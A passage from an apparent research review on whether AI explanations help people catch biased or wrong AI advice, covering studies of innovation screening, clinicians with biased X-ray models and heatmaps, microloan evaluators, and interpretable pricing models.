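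GPT-4 assessed each of the 48 entries on five criteria and recommended passing 20. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: with no AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. They had two and a half minutes per entry. Lane and colleagues treat the rationales as plausible text that fits the recommendation, not as a record of how GPT-4 reached it.

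| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when GPT-4 recommended failing | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The recommendation alone had most of the effect. Adding a rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, or when it recommended failing one on a factual criterion. But when it recommended failing an entry on a criterion that called for opinion or gut feeling, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. People were least inclined to agree with these recommendations on their own, and failed only 24% of such entries without AI. Rationales influenced experts and students to a similar degree, so knowing the field gave no clear protection.

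These figures show that people agreed more, but not whether they were wrong to. Later versions of the paper address this. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that people made better decisions with either form of AI help than without it. They also report that rationales brought no further improvement and may have led people to reject promising but unconventional projects.

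The newest version is more critical. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a news report that quotes it, states that recommendations alone improved people's decisions, while recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales made evaluators more likely to follow recommendations to reject projects that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The researchers conclude that people read the persuasive text instead of checking the project themselves.

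Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the same research, adds that the rationales led to fewer wrong approvals. If so, they mainly made people more willing to reject, whether or not rejection was right. In signal detection terms, the rationales shifted people's criterion without improving their sensitivity. This might suit fraud screening, but it would not suit a competition looking for unusual ideas.

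The "right" answers came from a panel of four experts, who may have been wrong about some projects. GPT-4's advice also had no deliberately planted bias. If most of the projects it wrongly rejected were unconventional, that would be a systematic error, and the rationales would have made people more likely to accept it, but the evidence for such a pattern is still tentative.

### Can people tell good reasoning from bad?

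Two experiments from 2026 measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones when given reasoning to read. Neither involved a social bias, but both are relevant to whether reading an AI's reasons helps people catch its errors.

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer.

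The table shows the results. The column for wrong answers follows from the other figures in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

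Palod and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace made as many correct judgements as people who saw both sides. Seeing the trace made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones.

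The researchers' own measure of "false trust", the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for people who saw no explanation (47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups). They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. But all of the groups had similar participants, so the comparison still suggests that explanations helped a little. Each group judged only 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments seem worth testing again because they were the only aid that noticeably lowered the acceptance of wrong answers.

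*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found much clearer benefits. Its participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI's suggested answers. Those who also saw a language model's rationales agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2%, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the suggestions) and answered correctly more often when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). Overall, they got 72.5% of questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the suggestions and 55.5% for people who saw explanations written by experts. Judging by these figures, the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people with the language model's rationales did better than they would have done by copying it.

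The LSAT result may differ from the screening result because an LSAT question contains everything people need to check an argument. Someone who reads a bad argument for option C can go back to the passage and see where it fails. An evaluator with two and a half minutes to judge a health project can't check an explanation as easily. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort.

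A hidden social bias is even harder to spot than the mistake in a faulty LSAT argument, which is on the page. The woman with "weaker references" may really have weaker references, and references may really matter for the job. A recruiter could check every step of the rationale and find nothing wrong, because the rationale leaves out the biased step. To find the bias, the recruiter would have to compare many cases and see whether weak references counted against men as well.

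### Reasons chosen to suit the reader

If an explanation doesn't have to match the AI's real reasons, a developer can choose it to please the reader. Suppose a system rejects a woman because of her gender, but she also scores slightly lower than her rival on education and references. The developer can have the explanation cite her education when the recruiter cares most about education, and her references when the recruiter cares most about references. Each recruiter then sees a reason they would have given, and has no cause to look for another.

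*Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) tested explanations of this kind with 167 people, who made decisions online in three tasks: one with objective answers, one about taste or opinion, and one with high stakes. The researchers inferred which criteria each participant used, then varied how closely the AI's explanations matched those criteria.

In the objective and subjective tasks, people agreed with the AI more often when its explanations were closer to their own criteria. In the high-stakes task, tailoring explanations in this way mainly improved people's impressions and did not lead to better decisions. A company that judged its explanations by user satisfaction would still have concluded that tailoring worked.

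Participants considered inaccurate tailored explanations much less acceptable in the high-stakes task than in the subjective one, and generally expected companies to disclose them. Tailoring also made people more alike in how easily the AI swayed them. An employer who has several recruiters review the same system may be counting on at least one to be sceptical, but there may not be one if each recruiter reads a rationale that fits their own views.

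## Do professionals use explanations better?

Most of the people misled by explanations in the earlier experiments were online workers playing loan officers or travel agents. They probably knew little about lending or hotel prices. Real loan officers and doctors know what good reasoning in their field looks like, so they might notice when an AI's reasons make no sense.

Despite their professional knowledge, recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, and clinicians followed biased advice about emergency calls. Hospital clinicians were also misled, although they saw explanations that were meant to look obviously wrong. But at a lending company in Asia, evaluators who saw explanations made better decisions than the algorithm did alone.

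### Heatmaps of the wrong part of the X-ray

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a biased AI. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. After seeing each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was to be a cause.

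Clinicians judged the first two patients without an AI and the next six with one. (For the last patient, they had advice from an imaginary colleague.) For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model that was reasonably accurate. For the other three, the model was biased about one of the diagnoses. The trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions of the bias, and each clinician saw only one:

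- The model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.
- It always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- It always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had most affected the prediction. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two examples. When the standard model predicted pneumonia, its heatmap highlighted a relevant area of the lung. The age-biased model's heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, because the researchers had trained the model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The heatmap for the model biased about heart failure highlighted body fat, according to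 Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). These heatmaps faithfully showed what the models used. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the researchers had made the errors obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

Without AI, clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed this, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

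| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have had no effect, increased the harm slightly, or reduced it by as much as two thirds. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heatmaps did not mitigate the harm, but it would be safer to say that they did not come close to eliminating it.

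Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. This fits the biases, which all made the models predict a disease too often.

This result is more discouraging than the dot experiment's because the clinicians were better off without the biased model. They only had to notice that something was wrong with it and ignore it, without knowing the direction or size of the bias. In the dot experiment, people who rejected the algorithm's advice had to rely on their own guesses, which were usually even worse.

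The study measured accuracy, so it can't show how many clinicians noticed the strange heatmaps. Some may have found them odd and followed the prediction anyway. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants had not known that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had ever used a decision support tool. Someone who has never heard of such biases might assume that the AI detects something in the bones that doctors can't see.

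According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers also suggest that clinicians need more training with explanations and that text might work better than images. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not what the model detected there. To understand the age bias, a doctor would have to see the highlighted spine, think of bone density, connect that with age, and realise that the model was treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. The doctor could skip these steps by reading the sentence "The model predicted pneumonia mainly because the patient is 84."

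The participants were treating imaginary patients in an online survey and were younger than average for their profession. Radiologists, who read X-rays for a living, might have done better.

### Later studies of clinicians

Heatmaps do not look much more useful in newer research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's predictions, and then with both predictions and heatmaps. The predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant increase. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust, so doctors may like heatmaps that do little to help them.

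Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites recent evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

If clinicians can't spot bad advice, a hospital could try to hide it from them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses, but showed no explanations. This time, they planted no bias and used the errors their model made on real patients. Some clinicians saw all of its predictions. Others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones, because a real system couldn't pick out the errors perfectly.

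The table shows clinicians' treatment decisions for the conditions where the model was wrong or would have deferred.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unnecessary treatment, but the clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they did without an AI. When the model showed nothing about a disease, they seem to have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had all been required to tick a box beforehand confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Another possibility is that the diagnoses the model did show came to mind more easily.

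### A lender whose evaluators improved on the AI

The more successful experiments took place in microlending, or making very small loans. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian microloan company whose evaluators decided on applications. They varied how much information the evaluators had about each applicant, whether the evaluators worked with an AI, and whether the evaluators saw explanations of its output.

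With less information, evaluators saw about 12 facts that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other lenders. With more, they saw about 60 others as well. These included purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online games, and how often the applicant visited places such as cinemas, shopping centres and hospitals. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), an article from Lu's own university, gives these default rates:

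| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators with about 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI with about 70 facts | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with about 70 facts and the AI's explanations | 3.1% |

Evaluators on their own did far worse than the AI, but evaluators working with the AI had about 40% fewer defaults than the AI alone. So people can improve on an AI that performs much better than they do, as long as they catch some of its mistakes and keep most of its other decisions.

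Evaluators improved on the AI's results only when they had both the extra information and the explanations. With 12 facts, for example, explanations lowered the default rate by about 2.5 points compared with evaluators working alone, but it was still far above the AI's best result.

A lender can reduce its default rate by approving fewer people, so these figures alone don't prove that the evaluators judged applicants better. But Lu and Zhang also report that predictions became more accurate and gender gaps narrowed.

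The gender gaps arose because the AI relied heavily on online gaming to judge whether people would repay, and men play more online games than women. In the lending experiment with online participants, explanations alone did little to help people see that an AI was using a proxy for gender. But the microloan evaluators at least partly corrected for such a proxy without being told to look for it.

Lu and Zhang attribute this to "rethinking". They start from the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They propose that a large amount of information makes the task challenging enough for people to think slowly, and that an explanation gives them an example to reason from. In their analysis, evaluators connected the new facts with previously overlooked ones that could correct the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI marks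 a woman down because she spends nothing on games. An evaluator who reads this might look for better evidence of how she handles money and find that she has always paid her phone bill on time.

The evaluator in this example can correct the error by deciding that gaming is poor evidence about this applicant, without thinking about gender. As in the hiring experiment with German and Turkish applicants, people may have reduced a social bias without recognising it as one.

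The evaluators' own preferences could also have narrowed the gap. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), which shares an author with the microloan study, found that evaluators on a microloan platform favoured women. If the AI disadvantaged women, this preference would have partly offset its bias without any rethinking by the evaluators. But a fixed preference would not easily explain why the gap narrowed only when evaluators had both extensive information and explanations, or why accuracy improved at the same time.

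### Disagreeing at the right time

*The Power of Disagreement*, another paper by Lu and colleagues, looks more closely at when evaluators override the algorithm. In its field experiment on loan applications, evaluators had either limited or rich information and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the benefit varied between the four conditions.

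In an interview, Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from the few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Showing them its key signals hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but their overrides became more selective and were more often right.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an algorithm is right about 90 of 100 applicants.

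| Evaluator | Corrective overrides | Detrimental overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the algorithm | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides 10 times, without the signals | 3 | 7 | 86 |
| Overrides 10 times, with the signals | 7 | 3 | 94 |
| Overrides 30 times | 9 | 21 | 78 |

Overriding an algorithm's yes-or-no recommendations improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. That is hard to achieve when the algorithm is this accurate. The last evaluator catches nine of the ten errors but still does worst. This is consistent with the finding in *The Power of Disagreement* that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

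The evaluators' most useful clue was "self-contradiction", the researchers' term for when the factors the algorithm highlighted did not fit together. For example, an algorithm might mark an applicant up for having a steady income and down for rarely changing jobs. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when they saw such contradictions, and these disagreements were more likely to be right. Evaluators whose way of deciding differed from the algorithm's also disagreed with it more, but this did not improve the results.

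In signal detection terms, the algorithm's signals improved evaluators' sensitivity and barely changed their criterion. The explanations in the dot experiment and the written rationales for health projects mostly shifted people's criterion, with little effect on their sensitivity.

Lu also says that working together made lending fairer, because evaluators rejected fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more risky ones. This does not by itself show that women and men, or any other groups, were treated more equally, because wrongful rejections would fall even if nine out of ten of the applicants who benefited were men.

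The two lending papers may not be independent evidence, because they have similar designs and list the same research grant. It would be safer to count them as one success until researchers repeat the result at another company.

### What could explain the difference

The hospital study and the lending experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Hospital study | Lending experiments |
|---|---|---|
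| Setting | Imaginary patients in a survey | Real loan applications |
| Explanation | Heatmap | Main factors behind the output |
| The AI's errors | Planted by researchers, in three of six cases | Natural, and uncommon |
| What the results cover | Biased and standard predictions separately | All applications together |

The last row matters more than it may seem. Suppose that the hospital's biased model affected only 5% of patients and the other 95% received standard predictions. If the effects in the study stayed the same, clinicians' accuracy without heatmaps would change by

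0.95 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 11.3 ≈ +2.2 points

With heatmaps, average accuracy would rise by about 3.7 points. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would consider both the AI and the heatmaps a success, even though patients over 80 got worse diagnoses. The AI would lower average accuracy only if the bias affected more than about 20% of patients, or 33% with heatmaps. The lending results could hide a similar group of applicants for whom the evaluators accepted the algorithm's errors. The smaller gender gaps are some reassurance about gender, but they don't show whether other groups were affected.

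#### Information to check the advice against

People can improve on an AI's judgement when they have information that the AI lacks. *Second Opinions* (2026) studied LendingClub, an American lender that randomly selects some borrowers for a human check. The reviewers charged some borrowers higher interest rates than the algorithm would have, and their adjustments predicted defaults better than the AI's prediction alone. At a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, loan officers interview borrowers online after seeing the AI's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) found that the officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, such as what they learned in the interview. However, a critique published by the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, points out that the researchers had to estimate the profits the company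 would have made by following the AI. They assumed that borrowers would have been equally likely to default if the loan's size or interest rate had been different.

Private information does not seem to explain the microloan results, though, because the AI also had the larger set of facts. The extra facts may have helped evaluators by giving them something to check the explanation against. If an evaluator has only 12 facts and the AI's explanation cites four of them, few others remain to check it against.

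Explanations might also help people decide where to look for more information. Liu (2022) found in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* that loan officers treat striking figures as "red flags" that show them where to gather more soft information. They could use a contradictory explanation in the same way. The clinicians in the survey had a lot of information about each patient, but they could not ask the patient a question or order another test.

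Information alone is not enough to protect professionals from an AI's bias. The clinicians had symptoms, laboratory results and an X-ray to compare with the AI's prediction, and the biased models still misled them.

#### The kind of explanation

A list of factors is easier to check than a heatmap. An evaluator can compare "steady income" with "rarely changes jobs" and see that they don't fit together, while a patch of colour on a spine contains no statement to contradict. But in the earlier lending experiment, the online participants who saw bar charts of named features made less fair decisions. So a list probably helps only people who know enough about the subject to judge whether the factors make sense, or who have some other reason to check them.

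Testing text explanations with doctors would help to settle this question. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, most research on doctors who use language models has looked at whether the models' diagnoses are right and neglected how the models' explanations affect doctors' decisions.

#### Practice

The clinicians knew their field but not the AI, which they used for only six patients. In the 2025 follow-up, Jabbour and colleagues compared the 78 clinicians who had used decision support tools at work with the 181 who had not. When the model hid its wrong predictions, the experienced users' accuracy returned to its normal level, and they left only 2 percentage points more conditions untreated than they did without AI, compared with 13 points more for the others. But visible wrong predictions lowered accuracy in both groups, by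 9 points among experienced users and 12 among the others. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be doctors, and the researchers did not test whether the differences between the groups were statistically significant.

Professional experience also helps, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

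#### Planted and natural errors

The model's natural errors in the follow-up study were about as harmful as the biases planted in the hospital study. The natural errors lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions by 12 points, and the planted biases lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11. This makes it less likely that the hospital result came from its biases being artificial, even though a model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 is cruder than most real ones, and clinicians may have trusted the researchers not to give them something so bad.

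The planted biases may also have been harder to catch because the biased models always gave a high likelihood of the disease, however weak the other evidence was. An ordinary algorithm may make more of its mistakes on borderline cases, where some factors point towards approval and others towards refusal. Explanations of such cases are more likely to look contradictory, which is the clue the loan evaluators used. If this is right, explanations will help professionals least when an AI is confidently and consistently wrong about a whole group.

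The loan evaluators may be better than the clinicians at recognising bias, or they may just have had easier errors to find. Researchers could test this by planting a consistent bias in the lender's algorithm and showing evaluators the same kind of explanation as before.

#### Whether correcting the bias pays

Evaluators at the microloan company could reduce the gender gap and predict repayment well at the same time. Unlike the online participants in the earlier lending and rental experiments, they did not have to choose between fairness and profit.

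In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. They were online participants rather than professional lenders, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or people who were not White, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

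This avoidance faded when the explanations seemed purely about finance, or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Chan therefore suggests that participants preferred not to know that they were profiting from discrimination. A loan officer on commission might have the same reason to avoid explanations.

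## How much detail should an explanation contain?

The microloan evaluators did best when they had about 70 facts about each applicant. Adding detail about the AI itself has had much less consistent results, partly because "more detail" can mean several different things.

Suppose a bank's AI refuses a loan and gives the explanation, "Main factors: income and postcode." The table shows three ways the bank could expand this.

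| Meaning of "more detail" | What the bank adds |
|---|---|
| More items | "The system learned from two million past loans." |
| More relevant items | "The applicant's sex also lowered the score." |
| More depth on one item | "Income lowered the score by 12 points: 5 for its size and 7 for its irregularity." |

A detail is relevant here if it helps people tell a biased AI from an unbiased one. Knowing that the AI learned from two million loans doesn't help, because an unbiased AI could have learned from just as many.

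### True facts that don't matter

In an experiment published in July 2026, Correll, Havens and Nourani added only irrelevant items. They called the result "trust junk", meaning material that makes people trust an AI without telling them anything useful about it. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, and that everyone else would pass.

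The researchers recruited participants online and divided them into groups of 28, 27 and 28. Each participant saw eight cases. Each group received a different amount of information, all of it true but irrelevant to how the model made its predictions. People with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, a difference of about one case in eight. The extra information also made people trust the model more and think better of it in other ways.

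The model's accuracy of 93.7% is a true fact that can mislead people because it sounds good. Most candidates pass the bar exam, so predicting that every candidate would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The discrimination therefore made the model less accurate than that simple rule.

The two figures also show what the model must have got wrong. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 948 pass, and the model judges 937 correctly. A model that passed everyone would judge 948 correctly. The two models differ only in how they treat Black men, so the Black men who pass must outnumber those who fail by 11. The table gives one possible breakdown. Its totals match the real figures, but I made up the number of Black men.

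| | Candidates | Right if everyone passes | Right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men who pass | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Black men who fail | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Others who pass | 930 | 930 | 930 |
| Others who fail | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 948 | 937 |

In this example, the model is right for 95% of the other candidates but only 28% of the Black men. The overall accuracy doesn't reveal this gap because so few of the candidates are Black men.

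Even with the least information, only 12 of the 28 participants (42.9%) noticed a problem with race or gender. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. They also saw only eight cases, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern.

A more important limit is that no group saw which features the model used. The experiment shows that irrelevant facts can make people more willing to accept a discriminatory model, but not whether those facts would distract them from a disclosure that the model had used race and sex. In the lending experiment with a gender bar, people noticed the direct bias when the explanation showed it. That experiment is worth repeating with irrelevant facts around the bar to test whether people still notice.

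### Seeing how a model works

People can overlook relevant facts in an explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers varied two things about the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants either saw how much weight it gave to each fact or saw only its prediction. The two-feature model worked like this:

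price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For ordinary apartments, the researchers chose examples where the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed. Using eight features instead of two adds more items to the explanation, while showing the weights adds depth because people can see how much each item counts.

The crucial test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model ignored how odd this was and added $350,000 for each bathroom:

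3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

If the apartment had one bathroom instead of three, the model would have predicted a price of $816,000. Anyone who saw the weights could have worked out that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000. People who couldn't see the weights had only the facts about the apartment and the prediction, which the researchers rounded to $1.5 million.

Yet people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's excessive price. The table shows how this result changed across the experiments.

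| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the weights make people correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated all the prices before seeing the model | No clear difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's prediction first | Yes (p < 0.001) |
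| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartment | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

The harm was modest. Judging by the test statistics, when people saw the weights, their estimates moved about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations towards the model's price. The evidence was mixed for a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

Seeing the weights of the two-feature model helped people understand it, and they were much better than the other groups at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model followed theirs, although following it would have improved their estimates.

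#### Why the weights got in the way

One of the two explanations Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before they saw it, and their guess stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. People who knew the weights could guess the model's excessive price quite well, which may have raised their own estimates. People who did not know the weights often assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses were lower.

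The other explanation was information overload. People who were busy looking at weights may not have noticed that the apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still corrected the model less, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also warned half the participants in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asked them to take this into account. The warning made people correct the model's price more, and those who saw the weights now corrected it as much as the others. For a second, even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.101).

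This supports the overload account. If people had followed the model because understanding it made them trust it more, a message about the apartment should not have removed the difference so completely. The third experiment also fits, since people who had estimated all the prices beforehand had already looked at each apartment without the model. But it is weaker evidence because it also changed several other things.

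In an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, the researchers also found that people who saw the fullest display, with all the weights of the eight-feature model, were the worst at guessing its predictions, strayed furthest from its advice on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates. The number of features did not strongly affect whether people caught the large mistake, so having more items on the screen was probably not, by itself, why people missed it.

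#### Who can use the weights

The researchers had used the model's weights to find its weakness. They saw that it added a lot to the price for every extra bathroom, and designed apartments that would expose this. Their participants had the same information but were trying to price one apartment after another. A weight of $350,000 per bathroom is sensible for most apartments, so a person has to think about unusual ones to see what is wrong with it.

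Something similar may happen with a biased hiring system. An auditor who reads that the system deducts points for career breaks can ask who this will affect and soon think of mothers. A recruiter who has to review 50 applications may see the same deduction on every relevant one without ever asking who it affects. So it could make sense to give the full workings to people who examine the system and a short warning to people who use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks to see them, and alerting users to unusual cases.

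However, the warning relied on the researchers knowing which apartments would mislead the model. A developer can train a second model to flag unusual cases, but the victims of a social bias may not be unusual. For example, a hiring system can reject women with ordinary CVs.

The apartment experiments also had only a few unusual cases each, so they tested whether people could catch a large mistake rather than recognise a pattern of mistakes. The participants were online workers, whereas an estate agent would probably have noticed the third bathroom. Still, three separate groups showed the same harm, which makes the finding more solid than most in this field.

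### Breaking one score into parts

An explanation can also add detail by showing the judgements behind an overall score. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested this in *Check the box!* (2023) with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who used an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants.

About half of the participants saw a single percentage for how well each applicant matched the job. The others saw three ratings out of five, for education, abilities and personality. Everyone could click through to pages with more about each applicant, and they needed these pages to discover the mistakes the researchers had planted in the dashboard. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title.

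The researchers also varied the instructions. Some participants read a warning that similar systems had made errors and that they should check the dashboard's assessments. Others read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. The rest received only basic information.

| | Basic information | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
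|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more, though the difference was statistically significant on only some of the researchers' measures of checking. The warning did not clearly improve people's choices. The reminder of responsibility had no clear effect on checking or choices.

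People who had read the warning also rated their own decisions significantly higher than people with basic information did. Some of this difference may reflect accurate self-assessment rather than false confidence. Two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking, and someone who had opened more pages could truthfully rate themselves higher on both.

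Replacing the single score with three ratings did not clearly help either. People who saw the ratings spent longer on the overview page (181 seconds compared with 106 for the first job), but did no more checking elsewhere. They made 4.28 correct choices for the first job, compared with 4.17 for people who saw the single score, and 4.43 compared with 4.26 for the second. These differences could easily be due to chance.

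Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend less aggregated data, meaning more separate ratings and fewer overall scores. Their results don't support this, but they don't show that separate ratings are useless either, because every group got more than four out of five right on average, which left little room for improvement. Across all participants, those who checked the applicants' pages more also chose better. Checking may therefore be valuable, even though this experiment could not show that the warning led to better choices. But it may also be that conscientious people both check more and choose better.

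#### When the parts agree

A larger experiment suggests that breaking a prediction into parts can make people follow it more, whether or not it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only its combined advice, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications.

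Showing people the two parts made them follow the advice more often when the parts agreed, but made no difference when the parts disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time in both situations. People treated agreement as confirmation, even though it didn't make the advice any more likely to be right.

By the same reasoning, people who ignored a disagreement made no mistake. Outside this experiment, predictions are often less reliable when the separate assessments disagree. The loan evaluators in Asia benefited from noticing when an algorithm's main factors contradicted each other, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites another study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. The paper suggests showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict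 means for the system's reliability.

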